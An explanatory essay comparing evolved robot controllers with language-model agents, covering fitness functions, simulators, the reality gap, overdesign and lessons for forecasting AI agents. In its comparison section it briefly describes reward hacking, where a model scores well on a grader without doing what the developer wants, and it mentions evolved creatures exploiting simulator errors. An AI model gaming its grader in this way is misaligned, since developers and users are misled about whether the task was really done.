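# Lessons from evolved robot controllers for forecasting AI agents

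## What are evolved robot controllers and language-model agents?

Evolutionary robotics uses a computer version of natural selection to design robots and the programs that run them. The field took shape in the early 1990s. Researchers ran most of the evolution in simulation, where a computer could get through thousands of trials quickly. The results were often striking, but few of the programs did useful work on physical machines. Language-model agents, the AI systems that now write software and operate web browsers for their users, also acquire much of their skill by trial and error in software. A forecaster might therefore look to evolutionary robotics for guidance about language-model agents, though how far to trust that guidance depends on how the two kinds of system work.

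### The controller and the evolutionary loop

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Evolutionary roboticists have usually used a small artificial neural network, which is a set of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next, so changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics*, neural networks are preferred because they can take raw sensor input and issue low-level motor commands, so the designer has to assume very little about what a good solution looks like.

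Such a network can be tiny. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across with eight infrared proximity sensors and two motors. They connected every sensor to both motors, which took sixteen weights, and added a few connections between the two motor units so that the last command could influence the next. Every 300 milliseconds the network read the sensors and set the wheel speeds. An evolutionary algorithm found the weights using the following loop.

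1. The computer creates a population of controllers with random weights. Floreano and Mondada had 80.
2. Each controller gets a trial, in which it drives the robot for a fixed time. Theirs lasted 80 actions, or 24 seconds.
3. A fitness function turns what happened in the trial into a single number.
4. The computer selects parents for the next generation, giving controllers with higher scores more offspring.
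5. It mixes the weights of some pairs of offspring (crossover) and adds small random changes to some of the weights (mutation).
6. The new population goes back to step 2, and the loop repeats until the scores are good enough or time runs out.

Selection and mutation together move a population towards higher scores, but each does little alone. Meeden and Kumar (1998) point out in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics* that selection without variation only fills the population with copies of the best of the initial random controllers, while mutation without selection produces changes with no direction.

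The fitness function is where the experimenter's wishes enter. For Khepera, which had to move around a narrow corridor without hitting the walls, it was

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that spins on the spot at full speed has Δv = 1 and scores nothing. A robot pressed against a wall has i close to 1 and scores almost nothing. Because the three terms multiply, speed cannot make up for a collision.

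In the first generations, most of the controllers spun on the spot. By about the fiftieth, the best of them drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Over the trials they also settled at a top speed of 48 millimetres a second, although the motors could reach 80 and the formula set no speed limit. Floreano and Mondada put this down to the sensors, which updated too slowly for a faster robot to detect a wall in time.

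### Why researchers turned to simulation

All of that happened on a physical robot, and it was slow. A modest run of 50 candidates over 200 generations, at 30 seconds a trial, requires 10,000 trials. That is about 83 hours of continuous running on one machine, not counting repairs or the time needed to return the robot to its starting point. Floreano and Mondada needed about 39 minutes per generation, or about 65 hours for 100 generations, and their robot spent much of that time crashing into walls. Meeden and Kumar considered an hour per generation and several days per run normal for physical robots.

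Evolving controllers on real robots takes even longer when the tasks are more complex. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada evolved a controller that returned the robot to a charging area before its battery ran down. The robot was real, but they simulated the battery, whose charge lasted about 20 seconds and refilled instantly. The run took ten days. They estimated that it would have taken about six years with the real battery, which lasted 40 minutes and needed another 30 to recharge.

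Most of this time and wear can be avoided with a simulator, a program that uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to calculate what the sensors would register and how the body would move. It can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and nothing in it wears out. At 100 times real time, the 83 hours above would shrink to 50 minutes. Evolution in simulation could still be slow, though. Meeden and Kumar describe a rubbish-collecting Khepera whose evolution took about ten hours a run even in simulation. A controller evolved in simulation also might not work as well on the physical robot, a loss of performance later called the "reality gap".

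Another advantage of simulation is that the bodies don't have to exist in the real world, and the result that made the idea famous depended on this. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of simple blocks, letting the algorithm design their bodies as well as their controllers. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed creatures that had evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a target or fight for possession of a green cube. Each began as virtual genes with instructions for growing a body and the network that moved it. Some swimmers paddled with pairs of flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures moved like inchworms, some hopped, and others rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air.

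A run of 300 creatures over 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel supercomputer. Sims specified the task and the rules of growth, but did not design body parts such as flippers. Taylor and Massey write in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that the work "generated wide interest", and other researchers later reproduced it on ordinary PCs. The creatures existed only in simulation, and Sims suggested building physical versions as future work. His outtakes also show some creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

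### Soft robots

Sims's blocks were rigid, which kept the physics manageable. A soft robot's body is mostly flexible material such as silicone, usually moved by air pressure or tendons. Because the body gives way on contact, a soft gripper can mold itself to an oddly shaped object without any need to work out where each finger should go.

The same flexibility makes the body hard to simulate. A rigid part keeps its shape, so six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. An elastic body can deform at every point, so it has infinitely many degrees of freedom. *Correspondence-Free, Function-Based Sim-to-Real Learning for Deformable Surface Control* (2025) addresses this difficulty for devices such as an inflatable mannequin that imitates different human figures. Because no computer can track infinitely many quantities, the standard approach, the finite-element method, divides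 the body into small pieces and calculates the forces between neighbouring pieces. Using more pieces makes the simulation more accurate but slower. *Dynamic Shape Control of Soft Robots Enabled by Data-Driven Model Reduction* (2025) reports that a single timestep took about 15 seconds on a well-equipped desktop computer.

This can cancel the advantage of simulation. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) cites speeds for SOFA, a finite-element simulator, that range from 0.007 to 18.6 times real time depending on the task. At the slowest speed, the 10,000 trials from the earlier example would take about sixteen months on one computer, compared with three and a half days on the robot itself. The simplified simulator in the same paper reaches 350 times real time and would finish the trials in under 15 minutes, but it models less detail.

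Soft robots are hard to simulate accurately as well as quickly. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?*, Shentu, Baldassini and colleagues (2026) found no existing simulator that combined realistic material physics with contact, tendons and enough speed for learning. They built one for a tendon-driven arm, modelling the arm as a chain of 30 to 50 rigid links with springy joints. The chain agreed with the standard theory of flexible rods to within about 1% of the rod's length on average. Even after they tuned the model to the physical arm, its predicted tip position was off by 4.1% of the arm's length. They say the model leaves out tendon friction and assembly tolerances, among other things.

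Materials also cause problems, because many do not respond in proportion to the force on them. *SOFTMAP* (2026) names such unmodelled behaviour as a key obstacle to moving from simulation to real soft robots. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case, in robots assembled from hollow silicone cubes. Under pressure the cubes swelled into rough spheres, much as in the simulator, but under suction they buckled in ways that were hard to simulate, so the team allowed only swelling. The team also saw a possible benefit in softness, because a flexible foot settles onto whatever ground it meets, and the simulator may therefore not need to get every point of contact right.

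### Language-model agents

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A language-model agent is such a model pursuing a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a terminal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools and returns the results.

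Suppose the task is to repair a bug. The model produces a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input text. The model then produces an edit, followed by a command to run the program's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text too, and the model tries again. Khepera's controller went through the same kind of cycle, reading the sensors, acting, and reading them again, but its input was eight numbers rather than pages of text.

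Training begins with pretraining, in which a network with random initial weights predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the facts in the text, but the network learns a good deal about subjects such as programming and chemistry, because it is hard to predict the next line of a program or a chemistry textbook without that knowledge. Developers usually follow pretraining with a shorter round of training on examples of good answers.

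The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The software that contains the tasks and the grader is called a training environment. An environment for coding might hold a copy of a software project with a known bug, a terminal and a set of tests. The grader runs the tests and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Where no mechanical check exists, as with a written summary, the grader may be a second language model with a scoring guide. The model attempts each task many times, and its attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

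An evolutionary algorithm changes weights at random and keeps the versions that score well, while reinforcement learning uses the attempts to calculate which way to move each weight. In both, the score is the only information about whether the behaviour was any good.

### How the two line up

| | Evolved robot controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the training shapes | A small neural network | A large language model |
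| Where trials take place | Simulator (sometimes a physical robot) | Training environment |
| What gives the score | Fitness function | Grader |
| How improvement happens | Selection, crossover and mutation | Weight changes that favour better-scoring attempts |
| Link to the surroundings | Sensors and motors | Harness and tools |
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained model |
| Where it finally has to work | A physical robot at a useful task | Deployment: regular use by people who depend on the result |

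The fitness function and the grader are the closest match. Each stands in for what the developer wants, and a system can score well on either without delivering it. In language models, this is called reward hacking. The simulator and the training environment match more loosely. A simulated floor only imitates a floor, but a terminal in a training environment is usually real and runs the agent's code. The task and the circumstances around it are more likely to be artificial.

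The most obvious difference is the starting point. Floreano and Mondada describe their robot as starting from "a sort of tabula rasa". Everything its controller encoded about walls and corners came from the trials and the formula that scored them. A language-model agent can already read the instructions and write a plausible program when it enters its first training environment. It learned to do this from people's writing about the world, not from that environment or its grader. The model therefore has much less to learn from scratch during reinforcement learning, and the flaws of any one environment are a smaller share of what it has learned from.

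The contrast is not absolute, since some roboticists gave evolution a head start. Meeden and Kumar describe a team working with a camera-guided robot that found it too slow to start from random populations. The team picked one random controller with "interesting" behaviour and filled the next population with its clones, which saved some generations. Language-model agents have a much larger head start, because their training includes most of what people have written down.

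## What did evolutionary and soft robotics promise, and what reached use?

The early case for evolving robots was that engineers would soon be unable to design them by hand. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) pointed out that the number of possible interactions between the parts of a control system can grow much faster than the number of parts. They thought hand design was already close to its limit for real robots doing useful things, and they expected evolution to replace it. An engineer would only have to define a score for the task, and suitable controllers would emerge over the generations. They cited animals as proof that this could work, "given appropriate resources".

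Nolfi and Floreano made a similar case when they announced their 2000 book on the field. They described robots as artificial organisms that develop their own skills "without human intervention". A robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its controller, so engineers struggle to work out in advance which rules will produce the behaviour they want. Evolution avoids this problem by scoring the behaviour as a whole. Their examples of behaviours that had already been evolved included walking, collecting rubbish and returning to a charging station.

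In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) extended the promise to robots' bodies. They argued that robots were rare because teams of engineers had to design each model, and only mass production of things like toys, weapons and cash machines could recover the cost. They wanted an automatic process that would produce varied, working robots quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) reported Pollack's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that could cost millions to develop and sell for $5,000, when the customer could instead hire "a minimum-wage worker with a $100 manual vacuum". In the same report, Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory imagined sending building blocks into space and letting them evolve there.

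Lipson and Pollack had built something more modest. Their program started with 200 empty designs and added, removed or altered bars, actuators and artificial neurons. It scored each design by how far its centre of mass moved across a simulated floor in a fixed time. After 300 to 600 generations, the team chose some of the winners to 3D-print. Each body took between 12 and 22 hours to print, joints included, and someone then snapped in the motors. All three machines made this way crawled, although two covered much less ground than they had in simulation. None had sensors, so they could not react to anything around them. Maja Mataric, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told HPCwire that designing and manufacturing a body automatically was "an amazing feat", but that it was not at all clear how to do the same for sensors.

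### Early warnings

Mataric had been raising difficulties for some years. Mataric and Cliff (1996), in *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots*, identified several problems, which Watson (2002) sums up as a dilemma between simulators, which might be inaccurate, and real robots, which required long trials and were fragile. The warning came partly from inside the field, since her co-author, Dave Cliff, was one of the three who had expected evolution to replace hand design.

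In the 1992 paper, Harvey and colleagues considered simulation sensible in the short to medium term but had "strong doubts about its long term viability". They believed robots would need vision for any serious navigation, and simulating even a medium-resolution camera was very slow on the computers of the time. They concluded that researchers would eventually have to find ways to test many generations in the real world.

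Rodney Brooks of MIT was the best-known advocate of building controllers by hand in layers, debugging each simple behaviour before adding the next. He also saw potential in evolution. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics*, he argued in 1992 for giving the evolutionary algorithm information about regularities in the robot's body, such as symmetrically placed sensors, so that the controller could mirror them. Designers would then have had to supply some of the knowledge that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

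### What evolved controllers could do

After about fifteen years of experiments, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed the results in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, concentrating on work with real robots. They found that researchers had successfully evolved controllers for "only a handful of distinct tasks". The most common were moving around and reaching a target such as a light, each with or without avoiding obstacles. The typical robot was between 5 and 20 centimetres across and drove around a small arena on a desktop or a patch of laboratory floor.

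The most complex controllers combined three or four simple behaviours. One robot visited three places in a fixed order, another collected pegs and deposited them, and teams of robots searched a maze for each other's home marker. Controllers could be reliable on simple tasks. A small LEGO robot with two light sensors and one touch sensor found a lamp among obstacles in all 15 of its real-world trials. Other controllers failed. One winged robot learned to generate lift, but never enough to leave the ground. The survey points out that most attempts that produced no working controller will not have been published, so it probably understates how common failure was.

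Nelson and colleagues thought researchers had answered many of the early worries about transfer by producing controllers that worked on physical machines, so they did not blame simulators for the lack of progress. Nobody had shown that the same methods could produce complex behaviour, and they described the field as still "somewhat on the fringes" of research on autonomous robots. But their evidence on transfer came mostly from easy tasks, and a controller for a harder task may depend on more of the details that a simulator gets wrong. Eight years later, *Evolutionary robotics* still listed the reality gap among the problems engineers in the field consistently faced, along with the time that trials on real robots take and the difficulty of steering evolution towards good solutions.

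### Evolved bodies and soft robots

Work on evolving robot bodies had produced even less. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, wrote in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015) that the number of physical robots with evolved bodies could "be counted on the fingers of one hand". Most researchers evolved only the controller, and those who evolved bodies often never built them. RoboGen, a newer project, had made the process much more accessible with free software and printable parts that fitted standard motors, but Winfield thought it had not advanced far conceptually beyond Lipson and Pollack's work.

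As far as Winfield knew, everyone who had built an evolved robot body had simulated the whole of evolution and constructed only the final winner. Building and testing every generation would take something like an automated factory. One aim of the Symbrion project was to avoid needing the factory by using robots that would themselves behave like evolving matter. He reports that it had "only limited success".

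New materials widened the range of possible robot bodies. *Evolutionary robotics* describes work from 2012 in which Hiller and Lipson evolved and fabricated soft robots that moved forward as their material repeatedly swelled and shrank. But humans design most soft robots. Researchers have used them for underwater exploration, rehabilitation and gripping.

In 2021, Elliot Hawkes, Carmel Majidi and Michael Tolley published a viewpoint called "Hard questions for soft robotics". Hawkes, a mechanical engineer, explained its origin in UC Santa Barbara's *How to Level Up Soft Robotics*. He and his colleagues had looked at publication data and seen "explosive growth over the last decade" in soft robotics, but he warned that some rapidly growing fields "never take root". The number of papers measures researchers' interest, and it can rise even if nobody outside the laboratory uses the robots.

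### A commercial robot and a swarm of boats

At least one evolved result reached customers. *Evolutionary robotics* reports that Sony included evolved gaits in the first version of AIBO, its four-legged robot. An AIBO gait depends on numbers that set the timing and position of the joints. In several of the experiments that Nelson and colleagues surveyed, researchers evolved some of those numbers and left the rest of the gait program alone. Evolution's role was fairly small, since engineers already had a program that could walk and used evolution to improve its settings. In one experiment, the evolved gaits were 20% faster than the best that people had found by tuning the numbers themselves.

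Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) ran the most ambitious test outside a laboratory in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*. They built ten small boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about €300. Each boat carried GPS and a compass and broadcast its position to its neighbours every second. Each also ran its own copy of a neural network, which set its speed and turning rate ten times a second, and no central computer controlled the group.

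The team evolved the networks in a simple two-dimensional simulator. It did not model the water itself, only the boats' motion, which the team had measured on one real boat. To keep the controllers from relying on exact conditions, the team added noise to the simulated sensors and motors, included currents, and varied the number of boats and their starting positions. Each controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials. For homing, in which the boats had to reach a waypoint, the score rewarded them for closing the distance to it. In every task, the team multiplied the score by a safety factor

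S = 0.1 + 0.9 × min(d, 3) / 3

where d is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. If the boats always stayed at least three metres apart, S was 1 and the controller kept its full score. If two boats came into contact, it kept only a tenth.

The team then spent four days testing the best controllers in a partly enclosed basin in Lisbon, connected to the river Tagus. The wind reached 40 kilometres an hour, and the boats drifted twice as fast as the simulated ones. The main tests, with eight boats, gave these results:

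| Task | What the boats had to do | Result on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Travel between waypoints 40 m apart without colliding | All three controllers succeeded and performed much as in simulation |
| Dispersion | Spread out to 20 m from the nearest neighbour | The best controller was off by 2 m on average, against about 1 m in simulation; the other two did considerably worse |
| Clustering | Gather into one group from scattered positions | One controller did better than in simulation, one did worse and one did about the same |
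| Monitoring | Keep covering an area of 10,000 m² | Coverage was better than in simulation, because some real boats were faster |

In simulation, the dispersion controllers kept the boats in position by turning them in tight, slow circles, but the real boats made wider circles and wandered off. Other differences from the simulator mattered less. Motors often cut out for a while, which never happened in simulation, but the rest of the swarm carried on. When the team removed four of the eight boats during a monitoring run and later added two, coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats.

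Finally, the boats carried out a complete mission to measure water temperature across an area. They travelled there, spread out, patrolled, regrouped and returned to base. Evolution had produced each behaviour, but people had divided the mission into stages and decided how long each stage should last. Duarte and colleagues explain that it was hard to write a fitness function that expressed what they wanted for tasks this complex.

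This was still a trial, run by the developers. For practical use, they wrote, the boats would need to handle data from sensors such as cameras or sonar, cope more dependably with faults, and avoid other vessels safely and legally. They also wanted a faster way to produce new behaviours or change old ones. A more accurate simulator would help with some of this, particularly the sensors, but the existing controllers had mostly transferred well to the real boats, and much of what still prevented regular use was unrelated to the simulator's accuracy.

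### Tasks on which every beginner scores zero

An evolutionary algorithm selects parents by their scores, so if every controller in the first generation scores zero, it can only choose at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. Nolfi and Floreano explained it in the same article that promised robots developing without human intervention. The more complex the task, the less likely a random controller is to manage even part of it.

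The odds that a random controller scores at all fall quickly as a task gains steps. Suppose a task has three steps, a random controller has a 1% chance of getting through each, and partial success earns no credit. Only about one controller in a million will score, and a population of 100 has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing one that does.

One solution is to start with an easier version of the task. Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside an arena. The score was the time left when it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot began each trial already holding the peg. For the next 400, the peg was directly in front of its gripper, and for the last 100, the robot started from a random position. The best controllers learned the whole task in simulation, but the researchers had to know how a robot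 could do it in order to choose those stages.

Nolfi and Floreano hoped that competition would provide the stages automatically. They evolved one population of robots to chase and another to escape. Early prey would be easy to catch, so even a poor predator could score, and each side would then give the other a gradually harder task. They reported that this could produce progressively more complex solutions without end. According to the survey, however, both sides in their experiment became competent within about 25 generations, but their performance then rose and fell in cycles. Keeping past champions as opponents only partly reduced the cycling.

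### Scores that lead the wrong way

Sometimes scores do differ, but selecting the higher ones leads away from the solution. *Evolutionary robotics* illustrates this problem, called deception, with a robot in a maze whose fitness depends on how close it gets to the goal. If a wall blocks the direct route, a controller that drives straight at the wall finishes near the goal and scores well. One that has started on the long way round may finish further away and score worse, so selection removes it even though it was closer to solving the maze.

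An alternative called novelty search rewards controllers for ending up in places that earlier controllers did not reach, however far those places are from the goal. A controller that takes the long way round therefore has a chance of producing offspring. Researchers have also combined novelty with fitness to find controllers that do something new and perform the task well.

Experimenters could also guide evolution by putting more knowledge into the fitness function. The function for Floreano and Mondada's corridor robot, for example, rewarded turning the wheels fast, driving straight and keeping away from the walls. Nelson and colleagues found that much of the research used a function that "more or less defines how to achieve the intended task". Such a function makes evolution easier but reduces what evolution adds, because the designer has already worked out much of the answer.

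It was unclear how much of this help evolution needed. By the time of the survey, researchers had evolved controllers for all the common tasks using fitness functions that contained little or no information about how to do them. Even some of the most complex controllers had come from fairly uninformative fitness functions. But the survey reported no success on truly complex tasks with any kind of fitness function. It identified the fitness function, more than the efficiency of the algorithm, as the main limit on the field.

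### The cost of trials and the competition from engineers

Evolving controllers directly on hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but even a modest run of 10,000 trials takes more than three days. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, put a typical run at hundreds of thousands of evaluations, which would take months at the same pace. Some tasks would also destroy the robots. Nelson and colleagues considered an experiment in which robots had to survive physically to reproduce. With 50 robots, 100 generations and half the robots failing in each generation, it would use up 2,500 machines.

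Watson proposed running trials on many robots at once. This saves time, but somebody has to build and maintain the robots, and *Evolutionary robotics* notes that methods in which robots exchange genetic information depend on how often they meet. Running fewer trials can also make the result worse. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, by Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, describes an evolutionary method that had found fast, coordinated gaits for simulated robots but produced unimpressive ones when researchers used it directly on a physical robot.

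Evolved controllers also had to compete with hand-written ones, and sometimes they could. In the survey, an evolved LEGO robot drove slightly faster than one with a hand-written program, and the evolved teams in the maze game could compete with hand-designed opponents. These were small advantages on tasks that people already knew how to program. Most industrial robots do precisely defined jobs for which engineers have established methods, so their makers had little reason to set up a simulator, design a fitness function and wait for evolution to find a controller.

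Evolution had more to offer on tasks that nobody knew how to program. But on those tasks, random controllers were also likely to score zero, and designers were least able to break the job into easier stages. Evolved networks could also be harder to maintain. Duarte and colleagues name the difficulty of quickly modifying a behaviour as a concern with evolutionary robotics, and they expected that safety around other vessels might require some manually programmed behaviour.

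Other kinds of robot learning were not doing much better at the time. Nelson and colleagues observed that these methods had generally run into the same problem of how to guide a robot's learning without building a known solution into it. However, reinforcement learning later produced working legged robots and drones.

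## Why do controllers that work in simulation fail on real robots?

Researchers measure the reality gap by comparing a controller's scores in the simulator and on the physical robot:

reality gap = score in simulation − score in reality

If a walking robot covers 100 centimetres in the simulator and 70 on the laboratory floor, the gap is 30 centimetres. Researchers also express the gap as a percentage of the simulated score, here 30%, so they can compare tasks measured in different units.

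Evolved controllers usually do worse on the real robot than in simulation, and hardly ever better, because evolution favors controllers that the simulator overrates. Every simulator gets some things wrong. It may give the floor too little friction, or treat twenty robots as identical when their motors and sensors differ slightly. Such errors should overrate some controllers and underrate others, so a controller picked at random would be about as likely to do better on the robot as worse. But evolution keeps the controllers with the highest simulated scores, and a controller can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overrates it.

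### Why picking the best also picks the errors

Suppose that a controller's simulated score S is the sum of two parts:

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality, meaning the score it would get in reality, and E is the simulator's error. For any one controller, E is the reality gap. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, Q with a standard deviation of 1 and E with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are then twice as spread out as the real differences between controllers, but they do not favour any kind of controller.

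Suppose an experimenter picks the candidate with the highest simulated score, S, out of 1,000 random candidates. The variances of quality and error add up, so S has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's simulated score averages about 7.2. Quality contributes one fifth of the variance, so on average it makes up one fifth of a candidate's score. The winner should therefore score only about 1.4 in reality, and the other 5.8 is error. If the experimenter could have measured quality directly, the best of the same 1,000 candidates would have scored about 3.2.

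The gap grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates tried | Winner's simulated score | Expected real score | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

A single candidate chosen at random has no expected gap between its simulated and real scores, even though the simulator is just as inaccurate for it as for the others. Going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 adds more than two and a half points to the simulated score but only about half a point to the real one. A more accurate simulator narrows the gap by lowering the simulated score and raising the real one. If the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 in simulation and 2.3 in reality.

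The candidates in this example are independent draws, but in evolution offspring resemble their parents. If the simulator overrates a parent, it will probably overrate the offspring too, and further mutations can add to the error. An engineer working by hand has some protection against this. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that most engineers have a feel for what their simulation tools get wrong and avoid relying on it, whereas nothing stops an optimisation algorithm from relying on those errors.

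### A robot with every gait mapped

Mouret and colleagues illustrated the problem with a four-legged robot built from a hobby kit. It had eight motors, two in each leg, and each motor swung back and forth in a sine wave. Two numbers controlled the whole gait, the angle around which the joints swung and how far they swung. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

The team evolved these two numbers in a standard physics simulator, ran the process ten times and tried each winner on the real robot. The winners covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 in reality, which is 68% less. Their distances also varied far more on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres compared with 55 in simulation, so some winners must have walked reasonably well while others hardly moved.

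The researchers attribute most of the loss to two familiar weaknesses in simulating legged robots. The simulator could not calculate precisely how feet slip, so any gait that depended on complicated contact with the floor differed on the real robot. Fast gaits that keep the robot off balance are also hard to simulate, because a small error early in a stride can change all the motion that follows.

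Because the gait depended on only two control numbers, the team could map every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation, then estimated the points in between. This gave two maps of the same square, one real and one simulated, with one control number along each side and the distance covered shown as height.

The simulated map had four main peaks. The real one was noisier but simpler, and seemed to have only one important peak. The high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped in just one small zone. In one corner of the square, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot, so an evolutionary run that climbed the peak there would end with a useless controller. The errors were concentrated in particular regions and shared by neighbouring gaits, rather than scattered evenly from one gait to the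 next as in the arithmetic above. A population could therefore climb steadily up a slope that consisted mostly of error.

In the small zone of overlap, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulated and real movements also looked alike there. The simulator was therefore good enough for finding a decent gait, as long as the search stayed in the part of the map where the simulator was accurate.

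### Learning where the simulator is right

Mouret and colleagues propose a remedy called the transferability approach, which estimates during evolution how far to trust the simulator for each controller.

1. The algorithm evolves controllers in simulation as usual.
2. Every 20 generations, it picks the controller that differs most from the rest of the population, and the team tries that controller on the real robot.
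3. The team compares the robot's real path with its simulated path. The closer they are, the more transferable the controller is.
4. From these few tests, a statistical model predicts the transferability of every other controller. Its inputs come from the simulation: how far the robot travelled, how high its body was on average and which way it faced at the end.
5. Selection favours controllers that have both a high simulated score and a high predicted transferability.
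6. At the end, the team takes the best-scoring controller whose predicted transferability is above a chosen threshold.

The researchers argue that using the real tests to predict a gait's real score is much harder than using them to spot gaits that will not transfer. In their view, a model that could predict how far any gait will carry the robot would amount to a new simulator, and a handful of tests is not enough to learn the laws of motion. Spotting a gait that will not transfer may take only a crude rule. For example, robots in many simulators sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height would catch all of those cases.

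*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that with this method the robot walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, after 11 tests on the robot and 200,000 in simulation. This was about 10 centimetres less in simulation than with ordinary evolution in simulation, but 68 centimetres more in reality.

Mouret and colleagues also tried several alternatives with a similar number of real tests. Adjusting the best controller from simulation in ten further steps on the robot helped, but the gaits remained much worse than those from the transferability approach. Using models to predict the real score directly did not work significantly better than evolving controllers on the robot from the start with 20 tests.

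The method missed some gaits that covered about 1.5 metres on the real robot. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) object in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* that techniques of this kind restrict the search to what the simulator models well, which may favour simple movements over fast, dynamic ones. The quadruped was also an easy case, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. However, Cully and Mouret report that the method later produced walking controllers for six-legged and two-legged robots, with no more than 25 real tests each.

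A gait that transfers well can still be of little use. Cully and Mouret describe most evolved walking controllers as almost useless in robotics because they only make the robot walk in a straight line at a constant speed. Their algorithm evolved several hundred simple gaits at once for a six-legged robot, each taking it to a different point around its starting position. The transferability approach kept the gaits realistic with only a few dozen short trials on the robot. A planning program could then steer the robot by choosing one gait after another.

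### When more evolution makes the robot worse

In the arithmetic above, a longer search still improves the real score a little, but the result was worse in experiments with a swarm of small robots. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) evolved a neural network to control 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. The robots had four minutes to gather on either of two black spots on the floor, and the score was the share of robots on the more crowded spot at the end.

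The team ran evolution 30 times for 256 generations each and saved the best network at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They then tested every saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm. Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality, and both changes were statistically significant.

Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and compare it to overfitting in machine learning, where a network trained for too long on the same examples keeps improving on them while getting worse on new ones. The same can happen in evolution because selection depends only on the total score, which combines the controller's true quality with the simulator's error. A mutation that lowers true quality by one point but increases the simulator's overestimate by two still raises the score by one point. Early on, many mutations make a poor controller better.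 Later, fewer real improvements remain, and more of the gains come from error. If so, stopping earlier would give a better robot, although knowing when to stop would require tests on real robots. The researchers call their results preliminary because they cover one task and one evolutionary method.

Van Diggelen (2025), in *Robots Need Some Education*, looks for the same pattern in robots with different bodies. The experiment, from a 2021 paper with colleagues, used six bodies built from 3D-printed blocks and motorised hinges. The team chose them from 1,000 previously evolved designs to be as varied as possible. For each body, they ran evolution in simulation 31 times to find controllers that moved it as fast as possible across a flat floor. Each run had 100 generations of 60 controllers.

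Every tenth generation, the researchers took the best controller from each of the 31 runs and tested the one with the median score three times on the real robot. They chose the median so that one lucky run would not distort the results. They also tested the best controller from all the runs, for a total of 33 real trials per body. They measured the gap as the absolute difference between the simulated and real speeds.

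| Body | Real performance as evolution went on | Average gap (cm/s) | Change in gap per 10 generations (cm/s) | R² of the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | Improved at first, then fell away | 1.04 | +0.04 | 0.052 |
| Spider | Improved at first, then fell away | 1.09 | +0.09 | 0.202 |
| Snake | Improved at first, then fell away | 2.27 | +0.06 | 0.021 |
| Stingray | Never transferred well | 1.82 | +0.04 | 0.466 |
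| Blokky | Never transferred well | 1.92 | +0.01 | 0.003 |
| Salamander | Never transferred well | 2.25 | +0.11 | 0.559 |

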